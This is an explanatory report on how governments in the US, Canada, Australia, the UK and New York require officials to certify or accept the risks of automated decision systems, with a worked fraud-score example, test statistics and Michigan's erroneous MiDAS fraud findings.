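# Certifying government algorithms: who vouches that a system works, and what explanation is required

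## What does it mean to certify a government algorithm?

Public bodies use software to help decide who receives a benefit, whose visa application needs a closer look and whom to investigate. Many governments now require a responsible official to approve such software, accept its risks or vouch for it in writing before staff may use it. Canada introduced rules of this kind in 2019, and US federal agencies follow a memorandum issued in April 2025. The official's act may be called approval, authorisation, risk acceptance or declaration. Here, "certification" covers all of these and means a written statement by an identifiable person that a system meets stated requirements. The signatory is the official who signs the statement or is named as responsible for it.

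### What counts as an automated decision system

An automated decision system, or government algorithm, is software that makes or supports a public body's decision about a person. It may follow fixed rules written by officials, or it may use machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from past cases. Canada's definition is very broad. The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes a score that an officer reads before making the final decision. It excludes a program that turns away applicants under 18 because a regulation sets that minimum age, since the program replaces nobody's judgement.

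The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) covers only artificial intelligence and reserves its main safeguards for "high-impact AI". According to Langevin's *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026), a system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, material, binding or similarly significant effects.

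A hypothetical benefits agency illustrates the difference. It receives far more claims than its investigators can open, so it buys a fraud score from a software company. The company's model, trained on past investigations, scores each new claim. The agency ranks the claims by score, and investigators start at the top of the list. A caseworker then decides whether to stop the payment, ask for more documents or leave the claimant alone.

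In Canada this score would plainly fall under the directive, because the guide lists scoring a client and estimating the probability of fraud as examples. Whether the score meets the American test is arguable. The agency could say that the score only orders a queue and that a person stops the payment. A claimant could answer that the agency also decides whom to investigate, and that the score is almost the only basis for that decision.

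### Checking an output and approving a system

People can oversee the fraud score at two points. Before the agency scores anybody, a signatory asks whether it should use the score at all. Once the score is in use, a case reviewer, here the caseworker, checks whether the flag on an individual claim makes sense.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, uses "human oversight" only for human judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction, such as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. Green treats approval of the whole system as part of "institutional oversight". Before an amendment in June 2025, Canada's directive also separated the two. For systems in the upper two of its four impact levels, it required a human to make the final decision in each case and,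 separately, someone at the top of government to approve the system's operation.

Experts disagree about which of the two protects people better. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, leans towards the individual check. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats oversight of a running system as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. Green, who is far more sceptical, compared 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight with research on how people work with algorithms, and concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies expect of them. Under Green's proposal, the agency must first justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human checking it relies on works, and the public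 must then be able to review and approve that justification before use begins.

The disagreement narrows when we consider what the caseworker and the signatory can each see, because neither can do the other's job. The caseworker may learn of a hardship that no database records, but sees one claim at a time and so cannot notice that the score is wrong more often for, say, seasonal workers. The signatory can find that pattern in test results covering many claims, but knows nothing about the individual claimant.

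The signatory's decision comes first and shapes the caseworker's. Whoever approves the system also decides how much time caseworkers get per claim, what they see on the screen and whether they can safely disagree with the system. Durham Constabulary in England introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision, but EDPS reports that in practice they frequently followed the tool. A signatory therefore needs evidence for the statement that "a human makes the final decision", as for any other claim about the system.

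### What a certificate adds to a test, an audit or a published record

Engineers and standards bodies developed terms for vouching for products long before people worried about algorithms. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the usual sequence. Somebody sets requirements for a product. Somebody then gathers evidence, decides whether it shows that the product meets them, and issues a statement to that effect, called an attestation. Repeated checks afterwards, called surveillance, help show that the statement is still valid.

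Testing is part of gathering evidence. The benefits agency could run the fraud score on old claims whose outcomes it already knows and count the mistakes. Someone must still decide whether that number is tolerable in a system that sends investigators to people's doors. Certification adds that decision and the name of whoever made it.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for these terms, defines an audit roughly as an objective evaluation of how far something fulfils requirements set beforehand. An audit can inform the decision to issue a certificate. With government systems, the word more often refers to a later examination, when auditors check whether the agency did what it had promised and whether the system still behaves as it did when it was approved.

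Transparency also differs from certification, because it means publishing what exists. Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes a public register of federal AI systems, which officials compiled from impact assessments, access-to-information requests, answers to parliamentary questions and similar records. Citizens can learn from such a register that a system exists and what it is for, but listing a system does not mean that anyone has vouched for it. An agency could also certify a system thoroughly without publishing anything about it.

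As with product standards, a certificate for a government algorithm covers only the requirements it was assessed against. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a standard for the electrical safety of a coffee pot's cord does not cover the heating element. Similarly, a certificate that the fraud score is secure does not show whether it is accurate. ISO/IEC also note that an attestation does not by itself create a contractual or other legal guarantee, so what a claimant can do about a wrong certificate depends on other law.

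Governments are looser than engineers about who can certify a system. ISO and IEC reserve "certification" for a statement by an independent third party, and call a provider's statement about its own product a "declaration". By that standard, most of what government officials sign is not certification.

The American signature differs in substance as well as in name. Agencies must write an impact assessment for high-impact AI that documents the system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards. According to Langevin, the assessment must include the signature of an individual who accepts the risk. An official who certifies that the fraud score stays within a stated error limit makes a claim that a test could disprove, whereas accepting the remaining risk is a judgement. Critics can call that judgement reckless, but they will find it much harder to prove false.

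### The five claims

The rules vary a good deal in wording, but the statements they call for fall under five heads. Canada's directive has duties under every one of them, including tests for unintended bias, lawful handling of data, security risk assessments, early legal advice and a meaningful explanation to the person affected. For the fraud score, a signatory who took on all five would have to vouch for the following:

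- **Performance.** The score ranks claims as well as the company promised, on this agency's own claimants and not just on the company's test data. This includes how often it points at honest people.
- **Personal data.** The agency collected the records lawfully, may reuse them to look for fraud, keeps them accurate and up to date, and disposes of them when it should.
- **Security.** Outsiders cannot read the records or tamper with the scores, and the agency can go on paying claims if the system fails.
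- **Ethical and legal acceptability.** The law allows the agency to select people for investigation in this way, the selection does not discriminate unlawfully, claimants have a way to challenge the result, and the use is a defensible one for a public body in the first place.
- **Explainability.** The agency can tell a claimant, truthfully and usefully, why the system picked out that claim, and caseworkers understand the score well enough to question it.

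A system can meet one of these claims and fail another. A very accurate score may draw on records that the agency had no right to use. A rule that anyone can explain in a sentence ("investigate everybody who has moved house twice this year") may be useless at finding fraud. The terms of purchase also matter, because if the company treats the model as a trade secret, the agency may be unable to test the first claim or honour the last. This is presumably why Canada's directive requires departments that license proprietary software to keep a right of access for testing.

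They also call for different expertise. A statistician can judge the first, a privacy lawyer the second, and a security engineer the third. A signatory who vouches for the whole system therefore relies mostly on other people's work.

### Why governments want a name

Suppose the fraud score wrongly flags several hundred people and the agency stops their payments. The company will say that it built what the contract described. The technical staff installed what the company delivered, the manager trusted a favourable test report, and the caseworkers followed the ranking because the agency had told them to. All of them contributed to the harm, and each can, with some justification, blame someone else.

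In his 1980 article *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a decision of the modern state that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Computers make the problem worse. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified it in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability in societies that depend on computerised systems, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) extends her argument to machine learning. Green observes that policies that put a human in charge of each output let vendors and agencies shift the blame to that person, who is usually the least powerful one involved.

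Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, explains why the two obvious ways of assigning blame for harm fail. When individuals are blamed, punishment tends to fall on people who could not have prevented the harm, or a leader "takes responsibility" without facing any consequences. Blaming only the organisation makes everyone in it equally guilty or equally excused. The plea that somebody else would have done the same also fails, because if it excuses one official, it excuses them all, and nobody is responsible.

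Thompson thinks investigators can get further than they usually do if they describe the failure precisely. No single person is responsible for the harm a score did to claimants, but one person probably is responsible for the failure to test it on seasonal workers before launch, provided that somebody had the duty to make sure the test happened. Certification creates such a duty in advance. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) makes the general case for designating specific people as overseers beforehand, so that if they neglect the task "we will know whom to blame", even when many people contributed to the failure itself.

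Thompson's argument only partly supports certification. Thompson was writing about overseers who monitor how an organisation works, with disasters like the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill in mind, and insists that adding this duty to existing job descriptions is not enough. The US memorandum comes close to doing that. It tells agencies to let their heads delegate accountability for risk acceptance to "appropriate officials throughout the agency", so that they can act swiftly. Thompson also notes that when a leader publicly takes responsibility, the search for other responsible people often stops there. A signature on a form could likewise end the search before it reaches the company and the technical staff.

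### Who could certify

Thompson (2017) argues that an overseer must be independent, meaning free from undue pressure, and must know enough about the organisation to spot trouble. These conditions are hard to meet together because the people who know most are usually those most closely involved. The possible certifiers of a government algorithm differ mainly in how well they meet each condition.

The vendor knows the model best and has the most to gain from a favourable answer. The programme's senior official has the authority to stop the system, but has little time or training to examine it and often has a stake in its success. Canada puts the burden on this official, and its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a compulsory questionnaire, records the name of the Assistant Deputy Minister in charge of the programme. A specialist officer, such as a privacy or security officer or the Chief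 AI Officer that each US agency must have, may understand one or two of the five claims very well but have no power over the programme.

US agencies must have high-impact AI reviewed internally by someone who did not build it. ISO/IEC define independence more strictly, as freedom from another's control or authority, and a reviewer who answers to the same agency head as the system's builders hardly has that freedom. The standard terms also fit the purchasing agency awkwardly. The agency is a "second party" to the software because it buys the fraud score, and ISO/IEC have no term for a second party's attestation. It is also a first party, vouching for itself, because it operates its own fraud checks.

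That leaves an outside body, such as a regulator, a certification company or a panel of academics, which has the best claim to independence but must learn nearly everything from the agency and the vendor. Outside experts already examine some systems without certifying them. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, departments must publish a peer review, or a summary of it, before a system at the second impact level or above goes live. The reviewers, who may come from universities or other institutions, inform the approval but do not grant it. EDPS gives an example of how little influence outside advisers can have when they cannot refuse. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group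 had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

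## Which official has to sign, and for what?

Federal rules in the United States and Canada both leave the decision to use an algorithm with officials inside government. American rules tend to give the signature to whoever runs the programme, while Canadian rules require more senior approval as the possible harm grows, up to a committee of cabinet ministers for the gravest systems. What the official agrees to also varies. It can mean accepting whatever risk remains, approving an assessment, or simply being recorded as the owner.

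### From impact assessment to signature in US agencies

Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, gave agencies a year to document that their high-impact AI follows a set of minimum practices. The deadline passed in April 2026, and an agency must now stop using any high-impact system that does not follow them. Intelligence agencies are exempt from these practices, and the memorandum does not cover national security systems.

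The fraud score would probably come under the practices. The memorandum presumes that AI used to detect fraudulent use of government services is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for what the agency does. An official who thinks the score doesn't meet that test must say so in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, who can overrule them.

Before launch the agency tests the system and completes an impact assessment, which must cover at least seven things:

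1. the system's purpose and expected benefit, compared with the way the agency does the job now
2. the quality of the data, their fitness for the purpose, and the capability of the model
3. possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, both of using the system and of not using it
4. a schedule for reassessment, and procedures for reassessing after a significant modification
5. direct costs and expected savings
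6. the results of an independent review
7. risk acceptance, with the signature of the individual who accepts the risk

Most of the evidence about whether the system works goes under the benefit and data headings. For the fraud score, the agency would have to compare the claims the score flags with the claims investigators already find by their own methods. However, the memorandum sets no minimum accuracy. A score that catches slightly more fraud but produces many more false accusations could still meet the form's requirements, as long as the assessment describes both effects honestly.

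The internal reviewer, who must have had no part in developing the system, has to identify "potential concerns or gaps" in the assessment, so the reviewer examines the document and not the software. The memorandum requires no particular qualifications and gives the reviewer no veto, but the agency must put the reviewer's comments in the assessment file and share them with the individual accepting the risk when that individual decides.

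Suppose the reviewer of the fraud score writes that nobody has tested it on seasonal workers. The signatory can order the test, decide not to use the score on seasonal workers' claims, or sign anyway. The memorandum does not require a written answer to the comment, but the comment stays on file. This may be the most useful thing about the procedure, because the signatory cannot plead ignorance if the score later turns out to be wrong about seasonal workers.

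The memorandum does not prescribe any wording for the signature. An agency could have the signatory vouch for the test results, but the minimum is a signature accepting the risk. An official can properly sign even when the assessment estimates that one in three flags falls on an honest claimant. The memorandum uses the word "certify" only for exceptions. The Chief AI Officer certifies that a pilot may go ahead without the full safeguards and, once a year, that a waiver is still valid.

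Agencies must keep the assessment up to date as the system changes. A "significant modification" is a change to the system, or to the way staff use it, that would make the earlier evaluations misleading. If the benefits agency began to suspend payments automatically above a certain score, that would plainly qualify. The memorandum does not specify whether somebody must sign again after such a change. Because the assessment includes risk acceptance, an agency would find it hard to defend a revised assessment that still carried the old signature.

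### "The lowest appropriate level"

The Office of Management and Budget tells agency heads to enable "trained and accountable agency officials at the lowest appropriate level" to identify, assess, mitigate and accept risk. It does not say what the training should cover. In a footnote, it encourages agencies to pick officials who are accountable for the mission outcome of the AI use. In the benefits agency, that suggests the manager responsible for reducing fraudulent payments, rather than the head of the agency or the head of IT.

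The memorandum gives speed as the reason for this. A better reason is that the fraud manager knows what a wrong flag does to a claimant, sets the caseworkers' instructions and can switch the score off, whereas an agency head who had to sign for every high-impact system would probably read few of the files.

The same closeness is also the main weakness. A manager whose targets depend on finding fraud has an incentive to judge the remaining risk tolerable, and may find it hard to refuse a system that more senior people have already bought. Thompson's condition that an overseer be free from undue pressure is hard to meet in that position. The word "appropriate" lets an agency send graver cases to a higher official, but the memorandum gives no scale for deciding which cases are graver. It also allows the same official to assess, reduce and accept the risk, so the reviewer may be the only person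 in the chain without a stake in the result.

The Chief AI Officer does not have to sign, despite being the only official in the scheme who must have "significant expertise in AI". In large agencies the post carries senior executive rank. The officer sets up the process for independent review, keeps a central record of high-impact systems and oversees compliance. Large agencies must also have an AI governance board, with a chair at deputy secretary level and members from the legal, privacy and civil rights offices, among others. The memorandum does not require the board to approve individual systems. Only the officer can waive a requirement, and that power may not be delegated. Excusing the fraud score from one safeguard therefore takes a more senior person than accepting all the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place.

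M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, a March 2024 memorandum that required an agency to carry out an independent evaluation through its Chief AI Officer, an AI oversight board or an office that already did testing and evaluation. The evaluator had to review the impact assessment and the results of real-world tests, and make sure that the system worked as intended and that its expected benefits outweighed its risks. Under M-25-21, the reviewer only has to point out problems in the paperwork, and the person accepting the risk makes the judgement that follows. The Chief AI Officer, who could be the evaluator under M-24-10, now mainly designs the process in which others evaluate and sign.

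In the benefits agency, the analytics team might draft the assessment, with the privacy office supplying the part on personal data. A statistician from another division would review the draft. The fraud manager would read the statistician's comments and sign, and the Chief AI Officer's staff would enter the system in the central record. A different official may also have to approve the system as information technology, because the memorandum keeps risk acceptance separate from the older authorisation that federal information systems need.

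Outsiders may not learn who the fraud manager is. Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses and, every two years until 2036, a plan for complying with the memorandum. The memorandum itself does not require either document to give the names or posts of the people who accept risks, and it does not require agencies to publish the signed assessments.

### Canada's responsible official

Under the Treasury Board of Canada's directive, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme that uses the system is answerable for almost everything. An assistant deputy minister typically runs a large branch of a department and reports to its deputy head, the department's top civil servant, who is usually a deputy minister. Under the 2023 text, the deputy head could name "any other person" instead. The draft of the latest amendments changed this to "any other senior official", to keep the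 accountability at a suitable rank.

The assistant deputy minister has to consult the department's lawyers while the project is still a concept. Before launch, the official must also arrange staff training, an analysis of how the system affects different groups of people, and a review by outside experts. After launch, the official has to monitor the system's results, tell people how they can challenge a decision, and publish information on whether the system is meeting the programme's objectives.

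Many of these are duties to set up a process. The 2023 text required the assistant deputy minister to develop processes for testing the data and the model for unintended bias "and other factors that may unfairly impact the outcomes". It did not require the official to vouch that the tests came out well, and the clause did not mention accuracy. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which set the proposed amendments beside the existing wording, added accuracy and the infringement of human rights to the things that departments must test for, but the duty was still to develop processes.

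The central document is the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire used to rate a system from level I (little impact) to level IV (very high impact). According to the Government of Canada's page on the tool, departments should complete it at the beginning of the design phase and again shortly before launch, to check that the answers describe the system as built. They publish the second version, which includes the assistant deputy minister's name, so the public can find out who is accountable for a Canadian system. The American memorandum does not guarantee that the public can do this.

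The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) introduced a requirement that departments publish both the assessment and the findings of the expert review before the system goes live. People can then object to the fraud score before it has flagged anyone, when their objections are more useful.

### Peer review from level II

The Government of Canada's guide asks for at least one expert to carry out the compulsory peer review at levels II and III, and at least two at level IV, who must produce at least two independent reports. A reviewer should have at least five years' relevant work experience, although a department may accept a mixture of education and experience. The experience can be technical, such as building models or testing them for bias, or in ethics, privacy or public policy. The guide strongly recommends several reviewers at every level,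 because hardly anyone can judge both the technical side of a system and its ethical, privacy or policy side well.

The guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review. The reviewer first checks the answers in the impact assessment against the other documents, to confirm that the system is at the right level. If the answers need correcting, the review should stop until the department resolves the discrepancies, because the level determines nearly everything else, including who has to approve the system. The reviewer then examines the data, fairness, privacy, security, the choice of model and the department's plans for running the system.

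The depth of the review depends on access. Under the guide, reviewers should be able to examine the model "where possible" but need not reproduce its outputs. A reviewer of the fraud score might therefore read the vendor's test results carefully without running a claim through the model.

The report separates major issues from minor ones. A major issue casts doubt on the validity or quality of the project and will often require substantial changes before launch. The project lead then writes a response that either commits the department to changes or explains why it rejects a recommendation. Both documents go to the assistant deputy minister, who has to consider them before proceeding to launch. This is an improvement on the American arrangement, in which the signatory receives the comments but nobody has to answer them. The Canadian report should also include the reviewer's name and affiliation,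 although the department may publish only a summary of the report and can keep its response private.

The department chooses the reviewer and may pay for the work, though the guide itself counts payment as a possible conflict of interest. The guide recommends experts from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other's systems as a kind of exchange, but it presents both points as good practice, not requirements. It also sends the report no higher than the assistant deputy minister, even when someone more senior has to give the approval.

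A more serious gap is that systems at level I, the bottom of the scale, need no peer review. Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, so a department that wrongly scores a system at level I also avoids the reviewer whose first job would be to notice the mistake.

### Who approves the system at each level

Under the Treasury Board of Canada's 2023 text, a system at level I or II needed no separate approval to operate. A level III system needed approval from the deputy head, and a level IV system needed it from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers. If the fraud score were rated level III, the assistant deputy minister would be responsible for the assessment and the peer review, and the deputy head would decide whether the score could be put into use.

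Sending the decision upward makes a system easier to refuse. A deputy head can turn down a system that a branch has spent two years building, and ministers can turn down one that the deputy head wants. But each step takes the decision further from anyone who could examine the software. The directive does not require an assistant deputy minister, a deputy head or a minister to have technical knowledge, and they all depend on the same file.

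The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed to make these commitments more explicit. The assistant deputy minister would have to approve the impact assessment before the department published it, and approve each later revision. The official would also have to sign a report confirming that the system complied with the directive and submit it to the Secretariat. In the draft clause, this became a duty to approve a summary of how the use of the system is "fair, effective, transparent" and meets the directive's requirements. The accompanying draft of the directive also filled a gap at the two lowest impact levels, I and II, by requiring the assistant deputy minister's approval for those systems.

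The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to "strengthen senior-level accountability", according to its timeline of AI policies. At least part of the proposed approval duty became mandatory for departments. According to the government's October 2025 page on the assessment tool, subsection 6.1.3 of the directive requires departments to "review, approve and update" their published assessments. The 2023 version of that subsection mentioned only "reviewing and updating".

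The duty to get approval before first publication was probably adopted too, though the evidence is less direct. The page cites subsection 6.1.1 for the duty to publish the assessment and does not mention approval there. But the proposal paired approval of the original with approval of revisions, and it would be strange to require approval of every revision and not of the original. The signed summary was probably also kept in some form. The page refers to reporting requirements in subsections 6.5.1 and 6.5.2. The 2023 text had no 6.5.2, and the draft had given that number to the summary.

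It is unclear what approval a level II system now needs. The 2023 text required none, and the 2024 draft required the assistant deputy minister's. Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide by a company that helps governments complete these assessments, has deputy ministers personally authorising systems at both level II and level III. Button is selling its services and may have simplified the rules. All three documents give the same approval rules for levels III and IV. According to Button, systems older than the amendments had to comply by 24 June 2026, so the new duties no longer apply only to new software.

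### Owners, role titles and divided responsibility

New South Wales, unlike both federal governments, divides the responsibility. Its AI Assessment Framework, which state agencies use to assess their own projects, calls for separate named people to be responsible for the use of the system's output, the outcomes of the project, the technology and the data. It also expects them to have the seniority and skills for the role. For the fraud score, these might be the head of investigations, the programme's director, a chief technology officer and a data manager. This has an advantage over a single signatory who relies on everyone else, because each person understands what he or she is vouching for. But it also brings back the problem of many hands. If the score fails because the vendor trained it on another state's claimants, the data manager and the technology officer can each blame the other.

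Australia's federal policy on the responsible use of AI in government, as revised in December 2025, requires agencies to make one person the accountable owner of each AI use it covers. Unlike someone who only signs once, the owner has continuing responsibility, and someone else must take over when the owner changes jobs. Being the owner does not by itself commit that person to any particular statement about how well the system performs.

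The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires even less. It is a template for publishing information about algorithmic tools, with a field for the senior responsible owner, the official with overall responsibility for the tool. Published records generally give that official's job title rather than their name. A reader of the record for a British fraud score would learn which post is responsible for it, but not whether the person in that post had examined or approved it.

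New York State came closer to a true signature. The Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act, or LOADinG Act, which the governor signed in December 2024, required an impact assessment signed by one or more people responsible for meaningful human review of the system and for its lawful use. Those people had to understand the system's risks and limits and have the authority to change its decisions. The person who vouched for the system therefore also answered for the checking of its outputs, two jobs that the federal rules in Washington and Ottawa keep separate. An amendment in early 2025 shifted the law's focus to an inventory of the state's AI systems and the disclosure of tools used in employment decisions, and the requirement for a signed assessment appears to have been dropped.

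### Who has to state that the system works?

Hardly any official has to vouch that a system works. The American signatory accepts a risk but makes no claim about performance. M-24-10 required the evaluator, not the signatory, to establish that the system worked as intended, and that duty ended with the memorandum. Responsible officers in New South Wales and accountable owners in Australia's federal government answer for a system but don't have to declare that it meets a stated standard. The British entry only identifies a post, and New York's signature concerned lawful use.

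Canada comes closest to making an official vouch that a system works. When a deputy head approves a level III system, the permission implies some confidence in the system but doesn't state it. Under the 2024 draft, an assistant deputy minister would approve a summary explaining how the system is "effective", which is a claim that later evidence could contradict. How informative that claim is depends on whether the summary gives figures, since "effective" could mean that a fraud score finds twice as many overpayments as random checks, or just that the investigators like it. The European Union's AI Act requires a plainer statement, in which the provider of a high-risk system declares that it meets the law's requirements.

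| Rule | Who signs or is named | What the words commit that person to | Is the name public? | Must that person have technical competence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | An official at the "lowest appropriate level" | Accepting the risk of the AI use | Publication not required | Must be "trained", in what is left open |
| Canada, every level | Assistant deputy minister | Completing and publishing the assessment; approving revisions and probably the original | Yes, in the published assessment | No |
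| Canada, level III | Deputy head | Approving the system to operate | No separate duty to publish the name | No |
| Canada, level IV | Treasury Board | Approving the system to operate | The committee's membership is public | No |
| New South Wales AI Assessment Framework | Separate people for use, outcomes, technology and data | Answering for that part of the project | No general duty to publish | Skills suited to the role |
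| Australian federal policy, December 2025 | Accountable owner of each AI use | Answering for that use | No general duty to publish | No specific technical qualification |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Senior responsible owner | Overall responsibility for the tool | Usually the job title only | No |
| New York LOADinG Act, as signed in 2024 | One or more people responsible for human review | Lawful application and use of the system | Yes, with the published assessment, subject to redactions | Must understand the system's risks and limits |

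## How can a signatory know that the system does what is claimed?

A signatory can't check whether the fraud score is "effective" until somebody has written down what the score is for, what would count as success and how many mistakes the agency will tolerate. This has to happen before the test, because afterwards it is very tempting to choose whichever measure came out well.

### Making a claim testable

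A signatory first needs to know what the score will be used for, because a score can be good enough for one job and far too crude for another. The benefits agency wants the score to identify which claims its investigators should open first. Evidence that it does this well would not justify using it to stop anybody's payments.

The agency then needs an outcome it can count, but its records don't directly measure fraud. They cover overpayments, which include honest mistakes, and investigators' findings, which exist only for claims that somebody chose to open. If investigators used to concentrate on building workers, the records will show plenty of fraud among them and hardly any among people they rarely investigated. The Office of Management and Budget asks for "target variables that anticipate real-world outcomes" but leaves agencies to choose them. For the fraud score, the most trustworthy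 option is to have investigators open a random sample of claims, including some with low scores, without telling them the scores. This costs money and puts some honest people through an investigation, but without it the agency can hardly tell how much fraud the score misses.

The agency next sets the pass marks. It might require the score to flag at least 75% of fraudulent claims and at most 5% of honest ones. A statistician can advise on these numbers, but the signatory should decide how many honest people the agency may investigate to catch one fraudster, because that is a question of policy.

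The test claims must be new to the developer, because a model can partly memorise the cases it learned from. In its advice on buying AI, the Office of Management and Budget warns that a system trained on its own test data may look accurate in tests and do worse in use. The agency can guard against this by testing on claims from after the vendor finished training and withholding the outcomes from the vendor.

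Old files are also more complete and accurate than live ones. By the time a case closes, the late payslips have arrived and somebody has corrected the wrong dates, whereas the score is calculated from whatever is on file on the first day. The agency can find out how much this matters by scoring live claims for a few months without acting on the results. A small trial in which investigators see the scores should follow, since seeing them may change how they work.

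The score also has to beat what the agency already does. If investigators who follow tip-offs find fraud in 30% of the claims they open, a score whose flags are right 25% of the time may not be worth buying, unless it finds fraud that tip-offs miss.

### What "80% accurate" leaves out

Suppose the agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. The score flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

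| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Honest claims | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

The vendor can truthfully say that the score is "80% accurate at finding fraud", because it finds 1,600 of the 2,000 frauds. A caseworker who hears this will probably assume that a flagged claim has an 80% chance of being fraudulent. The real chance is about 25%, because only 1,600 of the 6,500 flagged claims are fraudulent. The other 4,900 are honest. The score flags only 5% of honest claims, but honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1.

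Other true figures mislead even more. The score classifies 94.7% of all claims correctly, but a program that never flagged anybody would be right 98% of the time, because only 2% of claims are fraudulent. If the vendor tested the same score on a file with equal numbers of fraudulent and honest claims, about 94% of its flags would be correct. The agency would see a much lower percentage, because fraud is much rarer among its actual claims.

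A score with a 25% success rate may be very useful for deciding which claims to investigate first. Investigators who picked claims at random would find fraud in 2% of them, so the score makes their time about twelve times as productive. It would be indefensible, though, to use the score as grounds for stopping a payment.

The overall rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose seasonal workers make 10,000 of the claims, 2% of them fraudulent, as for everyone else, and the score wrongly flags 15% of the honest ones, or 1,470 claims. If it wrongly flags 3.9% of the other honest claimants, it still meets the 5% limit overall, but seasonal workers receive 30% of the wrong flags while making up a tenth of the claimants. The pass marks therefore need to cover each group the agency has reason to worry about, as well as the total.

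### How many trials without an error are enough?

A vendor may offer a stricter version of the score and report that it flagged none of 50 honest claims. This proves very little, because a score that wrongly flags 2% of honest claims would still have a 36% chance of flagging none of the 50 (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

The general rule is easy to derive. If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the value of *p* that would make a clean result only 5% likely:

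(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is close to e^(−*pn*). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Any higher error rate would have made a result with no errors even less likely. Fifty trials without an error therefore support a claim that the error rate is at most about 6%, and a claim that it is under 1% needs about 300 such trials.

The 300 trials must be cases in which the error being measured could occur. To support a statement about wrongly flagged people, the agency needs 300 honest claims. To support a statement that the score misses fewer than 1% of frauds, it needs 300 fraudulent claims, and at a fraud rate of 2% it would have to check about 15,000 random claims to find them. Each group also needs its own 300 trials. If the score makes no errors on 300 claims but only 30 of them come from seasonal workers, the result supports an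 error limit of only about 10% for seasonal workers.

A single mistake raises the number of trials needed for the same 1% limit to roughly 475. The trials must also be independent, so 300 claims from one employer that share the same payroll records may give the agency little more evidence than one claim would. The vendor also cannot keep repeating the test until it gets a clean run. A score with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without a mistake, and the chance of at least one clean run in fourteen attempts is about 50%. A signatory should therefore ask how many tests the vendor ran, as well as the result of the last one.

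### Michigan's fraud findings

A much smaller test can show that a system is very bad. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the US state of Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud in unemployment claims and set penalties. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had been wrong 93% of the time. That figure comes from a state review of 22,427 fraud findings, which concluded that 20,965 were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) reported that the computer alone had decided the cases in that review.

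The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) describes a later, larger review of 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that it had passed to an investigator, or about 70% overall.

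These percentages are shares of the accusations, just as the 75% is the share of the fraud score's flags that fall on honest people. They do not show what share of all honest claimants MiDAS accused, or how much fraud it missed. But far fewer than 62,784 cases would have been enough to show that something was wrong. If 85% of the computer's findings would be overturned on review, a random sample of twenty from the first month would have contained about seventeen bad ones.

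The result also depends on what the reviewers counted as an error. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency explained that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to defraud anyone. MiDAS may therefore have been much better at detecting overpayments than at detecting fraud. It would have scored far higher on a test that counted any detected overpayment as a success than on one that required evidence of intent, although the penalties were for fraud.

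One assumption can produce thousands of errors. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, in an interim review, the agency had by then re-examined 14,454 cases in which staff had played some part and reversed 6,872 of them. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding depended on averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter. A claimant might earn $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other seven. Averaging spreads the wages over all 13 weeks, at about $460 each, so the claimant seems to have been working while claiming benefits.

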